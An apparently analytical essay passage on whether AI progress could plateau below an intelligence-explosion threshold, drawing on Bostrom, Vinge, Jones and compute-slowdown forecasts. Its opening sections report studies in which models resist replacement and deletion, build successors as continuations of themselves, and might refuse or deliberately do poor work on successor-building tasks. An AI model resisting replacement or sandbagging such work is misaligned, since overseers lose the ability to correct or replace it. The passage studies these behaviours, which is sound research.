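In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape their answers, and decide when to stop. Each model had three runs with no assigned goal, three with instructions to make itself happier and three with instructions to make itself better. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in all their runs, while GPT-4o chose to stop in only one of its nine. Grok-4 stopped when it had no goal or was told to make itself happier, but not when it was told to make itself better.

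Some models do stop, but apparently not for Salib's reason. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped within three rounds, saying that further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". A new prompt also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it poses much less of a successor problem than retraining. The difference between models matters more to a developer than the average, because anyone who wanted the loop to continue could choose a model that kept going.

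In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) studied attitudes to replacement more directly. They trained five open models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's parameters, its goal or its whole family of models. The statements expressed no preferences. Models trained to identify with their parameters became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace and delete them. Models trained to identify with their family became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject changes to their parameters, running process, goal or preferences.

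When Hao and Ho gave the trained models control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. This suggests that an AI might try to shape its successor instead of refusing to create one, and that developers could train away much of the reluctance. But the models were choosing between options in short hypothetical scenarios.

A better test would have capable agents do real research towards a new model. Experimenters could give them equally difficult tasks, some that would help build a successor and some unrelated to AI, and compare how often they refused or did poor work. If Salib is right, at least the agents with lasting goals should do worse on the successor tasks. They should improve if they get a reliable way to check that the successor will share their goals. If they don't, something other than the successor problem is holding them back.

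## How long could a whole civilisation stay below the threshold?

A reluctant AI, a treaty or a shortage of chips might delay an intelligence explosion for years or decades. To delay it for centuries, an obstacle would have to outlast governments, economic cycles and many generations of technology. Many obstacles would cause only a long delay, because people who kept working on them would eventually get past them. A plateau would last only if no amount of work could remove the obstacle, or if people permanently stopped trying.

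### Bostrom's plateau

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and "posthumanity", a level of development that radically changes the human condition. He also proposes a "technological completion conjecture", that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. He argues that funding decisions change the order in which capabilities arrive, but general progress eventually makes even a neglected technology easy enough to develop with a tiny effort.

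Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if some technology is physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or if people never develop it even though research continues.

If the conjecture is true, a last-task stall is only a delay. Human brains already choose research problems, so a physical system can do it, and AI should eventually learn to do it too. But an intelligence explosion is a pace of progress rather than a capability. If r is below 1 for every possible approach to AI, a civilisation could obtain every capability on Bostrom's list without an explosion. The conjecture is therefore a reason to expect a civilisation to cross the automation threshold, but it isn't evidence about whether it would cross the returns threshold.

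Bostrom considers it implausible that technology will stop near its present level. He then asks what could make it level off somewhat higher, before the human condition changes radically, and finds problems with three possible explanations:

- **Physical law.** Nothing in physics seems to rule out a posthuman condition.
- **Difficulty.** A long series of feasible steps only takes a long time. A permanent barrier would need something like an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, so that engineers couldn't build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. Such barriers would also have to block every route, including biotechnology and nanotechnology.
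- **Refusal.** People everywhere would have to give up the research for tens of thousands of years or more, with no country or underground movement able to continue it. The surveillance or mind control that enforced this might itself change human life so much that the result was no longer a plateau.

The point about difficulty applies well to AI, because developers improve it through many small steps and a failed experiment usually wastes only time and compute. The point about enforcement is weaker, because a world government that used advanced AI to police research might count as posthuman in Bostrom's sense and still keep self-improvement below the threshold.

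### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would bring about the Singularity if it was possible. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still thought the Singularity was the most likely future that avoids catastrophe, but considered how it might not happen.

In his "Age of Failed Dreams", nobody works out how to write the software. Ambitious projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them, and demand for better chips falls because no one can use them. Manufacturers slow down, and research on new materials stagnates without new generations of computers to support it. The investment loop runs in reverse, and hardware stops improving even though it may be far from a physical limit.

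By 2026, however, AI developers were using all the chips they could get. The mechanism could still work once AI was very capable, if further improvements stopped earning enough to pay for the next generation of chips. A software loop with r below 1 would then slow down on the chips it already had.

Vinge outlines three long-term futures in which the Singularity does not happen. In "A Return to MADness", a nuclear arms race resumes. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully and everyone enjoys a high standard of living for thousands of years. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted his talk, Vinge thought the last was the most likely.

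None of these scenarios is clearly permanent. Even in the Golden Age, Vinge expects people to become "something greater" after perhaps 20,000 or 50,000 years. The Wheel of Time resembles Bostrom's recurrent collapse, which requires some mechanism that repeatedly prevents civilisation from either dying out or advancing out of the cycle. Each recovery would also give civilisation another chance to cross the threshold.

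### When compute grows more slowly

A software loop below the threshold needs growing inputs to make steady progress, and those inputs may not keep growing at their recent pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizon. It assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit progress in algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Under that assumption, algorithmic efficiency doubles r times in the long run for each doubling of compute.

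They combine this with the fact that compute and the time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025. This makes the two growth rates proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Accounting for human researchers changes this result little. If staff numbers kept rising at their recent pace, halving the growth of compute would still slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent.

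Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which the growth of its compute slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than it otherwise would. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

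These dates already look too late, because the forecast starts with the time horizon doubling every seven months, while Tadepalli's more recent central estimate implies a doubling about every four months. For a long stall, the proportional relationship matters more than the dates. It also holds for a fully automated loop below the threshold, where halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the rate of software progress.

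Investment can't outgrow the economy for long, so research compute will eventually grow only as fast as the economy, plus whatever chip designers add by making computing cheaper. If AI doesn't speed up economic growth or chip improvements, software progress will slow greatly but won't stop.

### When the population shrinks

Over centuries, the number of people may matter as much as the number of chips. Jones (2022) points out in *The End of Economic Growth* that women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average. If this pattern spreads and persists, the world's population will shrink instead of levelling off.

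In Jones's model, people discover ideas according to the growth law. If the population falls at a rate η, the stock of knowledge approaches an upper limit:

A* = A₀ · (1 + β·g₀/(λ·η))^(1/β)

Here A₀ is today's knowledge and g₀ is its present growth rate. Jones uses a β between 2 and 3, which corresponds to an r of about a third. If knowledge initially grows by 1 percent a year and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, average income levels off only 60 to 90 percent above today's. Knowledge gets halfway to its limit in 85 to 133 years.

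The limit exists because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. With λ = 1, a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year for ever does as much research in total as today's population would do in a hundred years.

A small but constant population has no such limit, although its progress keeps slowing. The difference can be hard to see. With λ = 1 and β = 3, a thousand years of research by a constant population would raise income to only about 3.1 times today's level, while income under a shrinking population would level off at about 1.6 times.

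AI could remove the limit by doing the research itself, a possibility Jones acknowledged in an earlier version of the paper, in a passage that Schliesser (2022) quotes in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*. But in a last-task stall the limit would remain, because people must still do part of the research. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast, people must do the remaining tenth of the work, and their number falls by 1 percent a year. They would complete a thousand years' worth of research instead of a hundred, but income would level off at 3.1 times today's level instead of 1.6, which is only about double. Population decline could therefore turn a last-task stall into a lasting plateau.

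In a fully automated loop, shrinking the stock of chips would have the same effect as shrinking the population. The table shows what would happen to software under different trends in research compute, with λ = 1. In the last two rows, the first doubling takes six months.

| Research compute | Software at r = 0.5 | Software at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | Doubles every year | Doubles every six weeks |
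| Grows by 3 percent a year | Doubles every 23 years | Doubles every 2.6 years |
| Stays constant | After a century, the next doubling takes about 100 years | After a century, the next doubling takes about 8.5 years |
| Shrinks by 1 percent a year | Levels off at about 200 times its starting efficiency | Levels off at about 100 billion times its starting efficiency |

Progress has a ceiling only if the stock of chips shrinks, and at r = 0.9 that ceiling is extremely high. A hundred-billionfold improvement is near the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range for the limit of software itself. So a civilisation just below the threshold could make enormous progress for a century before it began to level off.

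A shrinking stock of chips could also stop a loop slightly above the threshold. The earlier example at r = 1.01 needs about 73 years on a constant stock to reach infinity. If the stock shrank by 2 percent a year, it would only ever supply as much computing as the constant stock does in 50 years, so the loop would level off.

### It takes only one society

Progress has often slowed in one part of the world and continued in another. The *End Notes* to William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* give an example. Between the eighth and twelfth centuries, the largest libraries in Muslim societies held hundreds of thousands of books, while the largest in Western Europe held fewer than a thousand. In the eighteenth century, Ottoman presses printed about 50,000 books and European presses about a billion. Historians disagree about when and how far science slowed in the Islamic world, but the slowdown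 there didn't stop science elsewhere.

MacAskill argues that a worldwide stagnation would eventually end for a similar reason. Cultures would keep changing over thousands of years, and sooner or later one that restarted growth would emerge, perhaps one with large families. This could take a long time. A larger population would take hundreds of years to make a country richer through new technology, so parents would need some other reason to have more children.

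The same argument applies to the threshold for an intelligence explosion. Suppose five independent societies each have a 5 percent chance per decade of crossing it. After a century, the chance that a particular society hasn't crossed is about 60 percent (0.95^10), but the chance that none of the five has crossed is about 8 percent (0.95^50). A plateau is therefore unlikely to last if it depends on every society separately failing or holding back.

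If one technical barrier, such as an r below 1, blocks all five societies, their number makes no difference, because competition adds attempts to cross the threshold but doesn't remove the barrier. A long plateau needs either a cause shared by every society, such as poor returns to research, or a rule that they all obey.

This also means a long wait would be evidence of a common barrier. Suppose people initially put the chance of such a barrier at 10 percent. If five independent societies try for a century and none crosses the threshold, that chance should rise to about 59 percent. If only one society was trying, it should rise to only about 16 percent, because a single society could easily fail by bad luck.

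Real societies are less independent than those in the example. They buy chips from the same few suppliers, read the same research and often copy the same approach to AI. Schliesser notes that MacAskill himself describes a "single global culture", which weakens the idea that some society will soon break away from the rest.

But more isolation isn't necessarily better. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut several human populations off from one another. According to research by the economist Michael Kremer, which Jones discusses, Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years, and the few people on nearby Flinders Island died out. Isolated societies make independent attempts, but each has fewer researchers and can't learn from the others.

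### What would make a delay permanent

In Bostrom's analysis, if each cycle of collapse and recovery brings some chance of escape or extinction, the cycles almost certainly end eventually, unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. Whether a stall is a delay or a lasting plateau depends on the same condition. If the world as a whole has a constant 5 percent chance per decade of crossing the threshold, it has about a 0.6 percent chance of staying below for a thousand years. But if the chance starts at 5 percent and halves every decade, the world has a 90 percent chance of never crossing.

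Cultural change, new approaches to AI and a steady supply of researchers would all keep the chance of crossing the threshold from shrinking, so they point to a long delay rather than a permanent stall. A permanent decline in researchers or chips could make that chance shrink. If every approach to AI had an r below 1, software alone would have no chance of crossing the threshold, though capability could still keep rising. For the civilisation to stay below the threshold, chip design and chip production would also have to fall short, because several feedback loops that are too weak on their own can combine into one that accelerates.

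A common rule could also last if its enforcement improved as fast as the means of evading it. Bostrom thinks a plateau has "a bit more staying power" than repeated collapse, because a very stable political system with much stronger surveillance could choose to keep things as they are. MacAskill's argument from cultural change assumes that the stagnant world has no artificial general intelligence, which he thinks could lock in one set of values permanently. A civilisation stalled just below the threshold might already have AI that capable. If so, it would have the best technology for crossing the threshold and also for preventing anyone from crossing it.

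Setting up such a rule would be the hard part. Schliesser objects that the argument for permanent lock-in depends on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to create an institution strong enough to defend itself, which he considers close to assuming world peace. If they did agree, the number of societies would no longer matter, and the plateau would last only as long as the institution. An institution with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each decade would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

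A long stall could also end in disaster. MacAskill thinks stagnation may be one of the largest sources of risk of extinction or permanent collapse, according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*. If a civilisation stalled below the threshold faced a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, it would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a thousand years.
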